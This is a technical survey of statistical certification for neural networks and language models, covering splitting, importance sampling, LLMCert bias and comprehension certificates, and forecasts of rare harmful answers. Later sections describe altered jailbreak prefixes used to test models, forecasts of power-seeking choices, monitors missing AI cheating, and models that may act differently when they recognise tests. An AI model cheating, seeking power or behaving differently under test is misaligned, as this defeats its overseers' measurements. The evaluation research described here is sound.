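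ProCerDCL is mainly for checking compilers, programs that convert a trained network into faster code and can slightly change its arithmetic. A violation is an input on which the original and compiled networks predict different classes. At a threshold of 0.1%, the tool accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided, using a median of 13,312 samples.

One known compiler bug replaced a smooth method of resizing images with a cruder one. Around each of the 30 test images, ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version after about 1,000 samples and accepted the corrected version. Ordinary testing would probably have found this bug too, since it changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on unperturbed images. Sampling also estimated how often the predictions differed near each image, which was about 6.5% on average.

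### What the guarantee assumes

All these calculations require independent samples from the stated distribution. Three thousand consecutive video frames from one drive are not independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Choosing the best of several networks on the same samples also weakens the guarantee, so Usama and Qadir divide their error probability by four when they compare four candidate updates. Even if the stated distribution does not match real use, drawing more samples from it will not reveal the mismatch.

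The violation test must also be correct. If it detects only half of all violations, 2,995 clean results support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

Finally, the network must stay the same, which can be difficult to ensure because graphics processors handle inputs in batches, and the batch size can affect rounding. Li and colleagues found that running inputs one at a time changed 4 of 25,088 decisions (0.016%) by a small digit classifier, enough to matter for a threshold of 0.01%. When Usama and Qadir changed the batches for two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 0.7% and 0.95% of the models' multiple-choice answers changed. A certificate for a tolerance smaller than these changes would need identical batching in testing and in use.

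### Randomized smoothing answers a worst-case question

Randomized smoothing also runs a network on many noisy copies of an input, but it certifies a worst-case property of a different classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often for x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

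Suppose f chooses class A on more than half of the noisy copies, with probability p_A. Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can reduce the probability of class A to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability stays above one half, and g keeps its answer, as long as d is less than

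R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. No perturbation shorter than that, even an adversarial one, can change g's prediction.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so testers usually draw 100,000 noisy copies of the input and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Even if f chooses class A every time, this limit is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Voráček points out that a fixed sample size is often wasteful, since ten samples may be enough to show that an input cannot be certified. In other cases 100,000 are too few, and the tester cannot add more because the first test has used up the allowed error probability. Confidence sequences solve both problems.

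On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 67%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the base classifier f may still have adversarial examples very close to x. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which requires running f many times for each prediction.

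However, a low violation probability for f does help g. Baluta and colleagues give the example of two classifiers. The first has a more distant nearest adversarial example than the second but misclassifies more of the surrounding inputs. Smoothing the second gives a better result, because g depends on how often f is right, not on how close f's nearest error is.

Baluta and colleagues also applied PROVERO to PixelDP, an early form of smoothing that certifies its own worst-case radius. This was the network that took 20,753 samples. At five times that radius, PROVERO returned "Yes" for θ = η = 1%, so with 99% confidence, at most 2% of the perturbed images in the larger ball change class. An attacker could still look for one of those images, whereas PixelDP certifies that its smaller ball contains none.

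## Estimating violations too rare for plain sampling

An error of one percentage point hardly matters if the violation probability is 20%, but it makes an estimate of one in a million worthless. For rare violations, the relative error is more informative. This is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability p, and for N independent samples it equals

√((1 − p) / (Np))

In the running example, where p is 2%, 4,900 uniform samples give a relative error of 10%. The same accuracy takes 100 million samples if p is one in a million, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

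When the sample is far too small, the estimate is usually too low. If p is one in a million and the tester draws 100,000 samples, about 90% of runs find no violation and give an estimate of zero. The other 10% overestimate p by a factor of at least ten. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect. After a run with no violations, the 95% upper limit is still valid, but at 3 in 100,000 it is thirty times the true probability.

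### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 as a way to estimate particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version to neural networks. Their version uses the property function s(x) as a score, which should rise as an input gets closer to a violation. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest output among the other classes minus the output of the original class.

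For a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the violation probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% of the samples reach, or at 0 if that score is positive.
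3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level, and discard the other samples.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N samples again.
5. Move every sample by M steps of a Markov chain, then return to step 2 unless the level is 0.

Each step of the chain proposes a small random move. If the input distribution is uniform, the chain accepts the move when the new input is in the input set and scores at or above the level, and otherwise leaves the sample where it is. After enough steps, a copied sample is almost a fresh draw from the inputs at or above the level.

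Suppose the limit on y in the running example is 0.4986 instead of 0.3. The violating corner then has short sides of about 0.0014 and an area of one millionth. If the chain works perfectly, the algorithm reaches the corner in six stages.

| Stage | Output y at the level | Short side of the remaining corner | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.447 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.01 |
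| 3 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.4955 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.4986 | 0.0014 | 0.000001 |

Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from N inputs, with a relative error of 3/√N. The errors of six independent stages combine to 7.3/√N, or 7.3% for N = 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 185 million inputs to reach the same error.

The saving is smaller than it looks because every step of the chain runs the network once. With 1,000 steps per sample, the setting Webb and colleagues used most, six stages take 60 million runs, about a third of what plain sampling needs. The advantage grows quickly for rarer events. At a probability of one in a trillion, twelve stages take 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 93 trillion for the same accuracy.

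If there are no violations, the levels keep rising towards 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

### How small the estimates get

Webb and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled all 500 of its properties and found that 172 can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported none for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs found no violations for eight of the 172, which puts the 95% upper limit on each one's violation probability at 3 in ten billion. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

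On image classifiers, splitting and plain sampling gave estimates that agreed wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. The largest network had about two million parameters, and each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million plain samples took about an hour. Images with more pixels needed longer chains. For handwritten digits, 250 steps were accurate enough, but the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 needed more.

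Webb and colleagues estimated the smallest probabilities in an experiment on robust training. They measured how often violations occurred as a digit classifier trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and treated any estimate below e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. The training also made violations rarer for perturbations of up to 0.2. For perturbations of up to 0.3, violations became more common again after about 20 rounds of training. A test that only checks whether violations exist would probably have missed this increase.

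A violation probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is negligible when the noise is random, but it can matter when an attacker chooses the input. Within a radius of 0.1, even a black pixel can take 26 grey levels, so a digit image has at least 10¹¹⁰⁹ variants. A fraction of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of them is at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the probability of a violation against an effective adversary.

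Nobody can check estimates for such rare violations against plain sampling. On the collision network, the detailed comparisons cover only properties with violation probabilities above about 3 in ten million. Below that, confidence in the estimates depends on the theoretical result that splitting is correct on average if the chain samples perfectly and the score has a continuous distribution.

### Replacing one sample at a time

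*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a version of splitting called the "last particle" algorithm. At each step it deletes the lowest-scoring of N samples and makes that sample's score the new level. It then copies one of the others and moves the copy by t steps of a Markov chain. Each deletion multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. The algorithm stops when all N samples are violations.

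If the chain produced independent samples, the number of deletions before this point would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). Tit and colleagues base a test on this result. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and an error level α, and the algorithm certifies the network after m deletions if it has not stopped earlier. They set m so that a network with a violation probability of p_c or more passes with probability at most α. For N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, m is 167. Because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_c, the test is feasible even for very small p_c.

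Two samples give a usable test but a very poor estimate. At p = 10⁻³⁰ the number of deletions averages 138, with a standard deviation of about 12. Each deletion halves the estimate, so it can easily be wrong by a factor of several thousand. The test is strict, because a network passes 99% of the time only if its violation probability is below about 10⁻⁴³. With 20 samples this threshold improves to 10⁻³⁴, but m rises to 1,470.

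Tit and colleagues calculate that their method needs about 10,000 times less computation than the algorithm of Webb and colleagues. They assume typical settings of about 1,000 samples and 1,000 chain steps for the older method, and 2 samples and 50 steps for theirs. Most of the reduction therefore comes from a much less accurate estimate and shorter chains. At equal accuracy and chain length, the Poisson result implies that deleting one sample at a time needs only about 40% fewer network runs than keeping the top 10%.

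On ImageNet, the test used 1,037 to 1,537 network runs per image for a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, where plain sampling would need 3 × 10¹⁵ samples without a violation. ResNet50, one of the two networks tested, passed on 81% of the test images at a perturbation radius of 0.02 and on 59% at 0.06. The test took about half a minute per image.

These tests used only 20 chain steps per copy on images with roughly 150,000 inputs, while Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000 steps on images with 3,072 inputs. Tit and colleagues' chain mixes every input with fresh Gaussian noise and may need fewer steps than a random walk, but their guarantee becomes exact only as the number of steps grows.

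### Using gradients to choose the moves

A random walk proposes moves in every direction, including those that lower the score. Both groups suggest replacing it with Langevin or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which use gradients to choose better moves. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) notes that Hamiltonian chains can improve subset simulation, which is what structural engineers call multi-level splitting.

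*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) applies the idea to neural networks with an estimator that computes gradients by backpropagation. This requires access to the network's internals, and computing a gradient usually takes two to three times as much computation as running the network. The sampler therefore saves time only if it reduces the number of steps by a larger factor.

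### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which violations are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each sample. If p(x) is the density of the original input distribution, the estimate is

Î = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(xₙ) ≥ 0] · p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)

In the one-in-a-million version of the running example, let q be uniform over the square where both inputs are above 0.99. This square has an area of 0.0001, so every sample has a weight of 0.0001, and 1% of the samples are violations. With 10,000 samples, about 100 will be violations, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples to reach the same relative error.

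The weights become very uneven when the input has many dimensions. Suppose p is Gaussian noise on 784 pixels and q is the same noise with a standard deviation 10% larger. The change is tiny for each pixel, but the weight is a product of 784 ratios, and it varies so much that about 160,000 weighted samples give only as much information as one ordinary sample when estimating a typical average. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for this reason.

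Moving Gaussian noise towards the violations works better than widening it. If the boundary of the violating set is flat and lies 4.75 standard deviations from the mean of the original noise, the violation probability is about one in a million. Centring q on the nearest violating point makes half the samples violations, and about 540 samples are then enough to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10%, in any number of dimensions. However, the tester first has to find that point, and real boundaries are usually curved.

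Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to direct the sampling. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. Bai, Huang and colleagues, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use mixed integer programming, a form of exact optimization, to search for "dominating points", the most likely points in different parts of the violating set, so that q can cover every part. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* trained a neural network to produce q and, in driving simulations, needed up to 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

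### Finding the regions by proof first

Mangal and colleagues require that two inputs at most δ apart usually give outputs at most k times as far apart. To check this, they place two copies of the network side by side and treat each pair of inputs as a single input to the combined network.

Their algorithm then works backwards from the forbidden outputs. It uses abstract interpretation, a method for computing sound approximations of what a program can do, to find a set of polyhedra that together contain every violating pair. Because the polyhedra also contain many acceptable pairs, the algorithm samples inside each one, rejects pairs more than δ apart and estimates the probability of the violations that remain. If these estimates sum to more than the tolerance ε across all polyhedra, the network fails.

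In the running example, bound propagation gave y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂), so an output above 0.4986 requires x₁ + x₂ > 1.9943. The corner where this holds has an area of 16 in a million and must contain every violation. Violations fill one sixteenth of it, so 1,500 samples from the corner give a relative error of 10%.

Mangal and colleagues published the algorithm without experiments, and it could run into two difficulties on large networks. First, bound propagation becomes looser with depth, so the polyhedra may cover nearly the whole input space, and sampling from them would then be little better than plain sampling. Second, the rejection step would discard practically every sample unless the polyhedra already exclude distant pairs. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time, but for two images with 784 independent uniform pixels, the probability that every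 pair of corresponding pixels is this close is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵.

### Where the estimates break

Splitting can miss a violating region that is separate from the others. Suppose the running example has a second violating region near (0, 0), with an area of 10 in a million, in addition to the corner with an area of one in a million. Suppose also that the inputs around this second region all have low scores. The true violation probability is then 11 in a million.

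With 1,000 initial samples, about 99% of runs start with none in the second region. The chain's small steps never reach it from the opposite corner, so these runs estimate about one in a million. In the other 1% of runs, an initial sample lands in the region, survives every stage and multiplies, which gives an estimate near 1,000 in a million. The average over many runs is correct, but almost every run is too low by a factor of eleven. If the tester does 30 runs, there is a 74% chance that they all miss the second region and agree closely on the low estimate.

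Importance sampling fails in the same way if q gives almost no weight to one of the violating regions. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that this can lead to dangerous underestimates that no diagnostic test detects.

A score can also be flat over much of the input space. If the bias in the running example is −1.6, the output is zero on 92% of the square. The level meant to keep the top 10% of samples is then zero, so every sample passes it and the algorithm makes no progress. The running estimate stays at 1, so it never falls below the minimum probability that would stop the algorithm. Using x₁ + x₂ − 1.6 as the score, without the ReLU, fixes this. Classifiers can have a similar problem if the score uses predicted probabilities, because a very confident network's probabilities may round to exactly 0 and 1.

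In other cases the score rises towards a local peak that contains no violations. This may have happened on ACAS Xu, where Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete verifier on 225 combinations of network and property. The test decided all six cases that the verifier left unsolved, but it also certified nine that the verifier had rejected. It made the same decisions in ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was too high, although it was 10⁻⁵⁰. With five inputs, a compact region of that size would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is much smaller than the usual spacing between single-precision numbers. It seems more likely that the search, which used two samples and 40 chain steps, sometimes got stuck.

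Chains that are too short leave the samples correlated. If the chains did not move at all, 10,000 samples would all be copies of a single draw after four stages. Webb and colleagues found that keeping the top 25% or 50% of samples, which requires more stages, made the estimates much more sensitive to the number of chain steps. Their error bars come from 30 repeated runs, so they measure random variation but not errors that all the runs share.

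### Estimates, confidence limits and proofs

A proven upper bound on the violation probability can be much higher than an accurate estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, all violations provably lie in the larger corner, so their probability is at most 16 in a million. If 94 of 1,500 samples from this corner are violations, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share is 5.1% to 7.6%. Multiplying by the corner's area gives an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 in a million for the violation probability. This interval is valid because the samples are independent and the proof rules out violations elsewhere. Most rare-event methods fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

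| Method | Result | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Estimate | Exact confidence interval |
| Multi-level splitting | Estimate | None; repeated runs show the random variation |
| Last particle | Pass or fail | False passes have probability at most α, if the chains are long enough |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | Approximate interval, unreliable if q misses a region |
| Algorithm of Mangal and colleagues | Pass or fail | None stated |

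*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* tries to fill this gap for importance sampling. It trains a neural classifier to learn the set of failures, combines the classifier with dominating points, and certifies bounds on the failure probability rather than the probability itself. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* notes that the leading method with a correctness guarantee gives only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions.

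A positive estimate from splitting proves that a violation exists, because the algorithm must have found one. A failed last-particle test proves the same. On four classifiers of digit images, with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, 15% of the images failed Tit and colleagues' test, so those images have violations. The worst-case verifier DeepPoly proved that 22% have none. The remaining 63% passed the test at a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵, but neither method shows whether they have any violations.

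## Probability guarantees for language models over distributions of prompts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The same prompt can therefore lead to an acceptable answer on one run and a violation on the next, so a probabilistic property has to account for randomness in the output as well as in the prompt.

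Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, see little use in worst-case properties here, because there will always be some prompt that produces a biased answer. Their tool, LLMCert-B, bounds a probability instead:

P[D(L(P₁), …, L(P_s)) = 0]

L is the model together with its sampling rule. The prompts P₁ to P_s come from a distribution Δ, and the judge D is a program that returns 0 if the answers are acceptable. Many properties can be checked with one prompt at a time, but testing for bias requires comparing the answers to prompts that differ only in, say, a person's gender.

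The prompt distribution, the sampling rule and the judge are all part of the specification, and changing any of them can change the probability. Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether the model refuses a harmful request, and the refusing token has a probability of 99%. Sampling at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so the violation probability is zero. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's own probabilities, so the violation probability is 1%, and a user who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one violation. Chaudhary and colleagues used temperature 1 but kept only the ten most probable tokens at each step, so an answer containing any other token could never occur in their tests.

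### Certifying answers to questions about a text

A related tool, LLMCert-C, bounds how often a model correctly answers questions about information in its prompt. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, generate the prompts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations. (In the published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), they call the ability reading comprehension.) Each specification fixes a starting entity, and the program draws a prompt as follows:

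1. Pick a path length between 2 and 5, with equal probability, and a random path of that length from the starting entity.
2. Write a question that names the starting entity and the relations, and asks for the last entity. A path from a film to its director to a city might give "Where was the director of this film born?"
3. Add a text about each entity on the path. For the general-knowledge graph, Wikidata5m, these are Wikipedia abstracts.
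4. In the noisy version, shuffle the texts and add a distractor, which is a text about an entity that has the right kind of relation to the path but does not lead to the answer.
5. List several possible answers, one of them correct.

The judge checks whether the model's answer matches the correct option. For each certificate, LLMCert-C draws 250 prompts and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer. If 175 answers are correct, the interval runs from 64% to 76%. Even if all 250 were correct, the lower limit would be 98.5%.

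The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer. PrimeKG is a medical knowledge graph. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Wikidata5m | Wikidata5m, noisy | PrimeKG | PrimeKG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83% | 43–56% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
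| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama (11B) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 50–61% | 32–45% | 85–92% | 70–81% |
| Llama (3B) | 43–55% | 27–39% | 80–89% | 70–80% |
| Llama (1B) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Compressing the weights of the five smaller models to four bits usually lowered both limits, by up to 12 percentage points.

The upper limits with noise are below the lower limits without it for seven of the eight models on Wikidata5m but only three on PrimeKG. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless describe this pattern as consistent and conclude that noise hurts every model. The noisy prompts also use distractors as wrong answer options, so part of the drop may come from harder options rather than from the noise in the text. The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to these averages over many starting entities.

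### Certifying the absence of bias

LLMCert-B takes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race and puts the same random prefix in front of both. One prefix distribution consists of 100 tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Another starts with a well-known jailbreak (a text that gets around a model's safety training), inserts each instruction from a second jailbreak with probability 20%, and then replaces each token with a random one with probability 1%. A third adds noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals.

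The table shows results for 250 pairs of prompts about people's professions. The intervals give average bounds on the probability that a pair of answers is unbiased.

| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Random prefixes | Altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
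| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 gave almost no biased answers with the original jailbreak, so testing only that text would have missed the effect of altering it. Some of the high scores come from refusals, which count as unbiased.

Each certificate uses only 50 samples. If all 50 are unbiased, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the intervals of 92% or 93% to 100% mean that the judge found almost no bias. These intervals can't distinguish a model that gives biased answers 1% of the time from one that does so 5% of the time.

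### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates that the lower limit on the probability of harm is zero when no sampled output is harmful. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton looked for methods that could estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 from about 65,000 runs of a model.

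Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish text fragments, with each token drawn independently. The event was that the model gave a chosen target token the highest score as the next token. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many prompts, so the estimates for the rarest targets could easily be off by half.

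Two of their methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but favours those that raise the target's score on average, according to the model's gradients. Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole prompts. If p(x) is the original probability of a prompt x and M(x) is the target's score, MHIS samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

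where T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. A Markov chain explores this distribution by replacing one token at a time. Unlike ITGIS, MHIS can take account of combinations, such as a target that scores highly only if the last two tokens match.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to numbers inside the network and doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the vector just before the final layer for each of 65,536 prompts. It splits each vector into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial vectors that would produce the target.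 About 32,000 prompts are enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event if the component and the remainder contribute equally to it, but QLD is no better than plain sampling if only one of them matters.

Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table averages the loss over the eight distributions.

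| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS is best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also depends on the prompts. On the four-layer model's Spanish prompts, both ITGIS and QLD beat MHIS.

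Even the best method, MHIS, is typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with about 14 for giving every target the same estimate, judging by the squared errors in log probability that Wu and Hilton report. These results benefit from a correction curve fitted to other targets whose true probabilities were known. Someone estimating a real rare failure would usually have no such data.

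QLD's main weakness is that it assumes the component and the remainder are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that this guarantees independence only under stronger conditions, such as a joint normal distribution. If both are unusually large on the same 1% of prompts, with random signs, they are uncorrelated, but after QLD recombines them, both are large only 0.01% of the time. Extra samples can't fix this, and Wu and Hilton found that QLD stopped improving before it matched importance sampling.

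They still think activation extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Every event in the experiments was the output of a single token at temperature 0, so it is unclear how either approach would work on long answers.

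### Forecasting from a test to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested full-size Claude models on 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how bad the worst of tens of thousands of prompts would be. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if the model refuses every time in a test. For one specific answer, they can compute it from the token probabilities in a single run of the model.

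The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each test prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. For each of the ten highest scores, find the share of test prompts that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected worst prompt among n.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, predicts a straight line for a broad class of distributions, so the forecast multiplies the logarithm of the elicitation probability p by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast shrinks it by another third at each further step. This gives 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000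 prompts, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They also tested whether different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

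| Forecast | Average error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer: probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful answer: share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Harmful answer: probability of at least one, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned action: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned action: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

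An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The paper also reports that 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The probability of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. For 500,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

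These forecasts have no confidence limits, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue for larger deployments, but a small test may miss a rare type of prompt that behaves differently, just as multi-level splitting can miss a separate violating region.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A certificate bounds how often the judge reports a violation. Let p be the true violation probability, f the share of violations that the judge misses (the false-negative rate) and g the share of acceptable outputs that it flags (the false-positive rate). The probability that it flags a random output is

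r = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose the true violation rate p is 0.1%. With a false-negative rate of 1% and no false positives, the measured rate r is 0.099%. The false-negative rate is ten times p, but it has little effect on r because it applies only to the few outputs that are violations. An upper bound of 0.1% from 2,995 samples with no detected violations becomes 0.101% after correcting for false negatives.

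With a false-positive rate of 1% and no false negatives, r is 1.1%, eleven times the true probability. A sample of 2,995 outputs would contain about 3 violations and 30 false alarms, so even a perfectly safe model would almost certainly have some outputs flagged. Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the tester knows their rate very precisely. If a judge flags 20 of 2,000 outputs that people have labelled acceptable, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.6% to 1.5%, which is far too wide to measure a violation probability of 0.1%. People could instead review every flagged output, but they would not find the violations that the judge missed.

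The judges in these experiments were much less accurate than that, or measured something narrower than the behaviour of interest. LLMCert-B's judge for the profession prompts matched the majority label of three human annotators on only 76% of 490 pairs of answers. Its certificates are valid for the judge's labels but could be very inaccurate for bias as people see it. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful instructions if it contained a certain keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the keyword would count too.

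*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses labelled attacks to compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on a judge's false-negative rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks, and the judge must catch all of them. The calculation assumes that the attacks are a random sample of those the judge will face. If violations occur in 0.1% of outputs, testers would need about 299,000 outputs to collect 299 violations. They may have to write their own examples instead, which could be easier to spot.

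The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its measured rates of cheating by AI models as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Many monitors rely on the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A false-negative rate measured on an older model may therefore be too low for a newer one.

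### When users adapt

A user who gets a refusal can try another kind of prompt, and this can greatly raise the probability of a biased answer. For Mistral 7B, the average upper limit on that probability was 8% with random prefixes, while the average lower limit was 58% when the same underlying questions were paired with altered jailbreaks. The certificate for random prefixes would therefore not apply to a user who switched to a jailbreak. Jones and colleagues did not test users who adapt, and list this as a limitation.

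In a conversation, each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers, so a distribution over single prompts can't describe the whole exchange. A tester could write a program that simulates the user and treat each whole conversation as one trial. The binomial interval would still be valid, but only for users who behave like the program. The same approach works for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, if each trial is a complete task. A certificate for single steps would be a much weaker guarantee. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance of at least one.

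### When models recognize tests

A model's output depends only on its input and the random draws used in sampling, so the model can behave differently in a test only if something in the input reveals that it is a test. For single answers, reusing real prompts would remove most of these clues. Removing them is harder for agents, because the tester also has to imitate the files, websites and people that the agent deals with.

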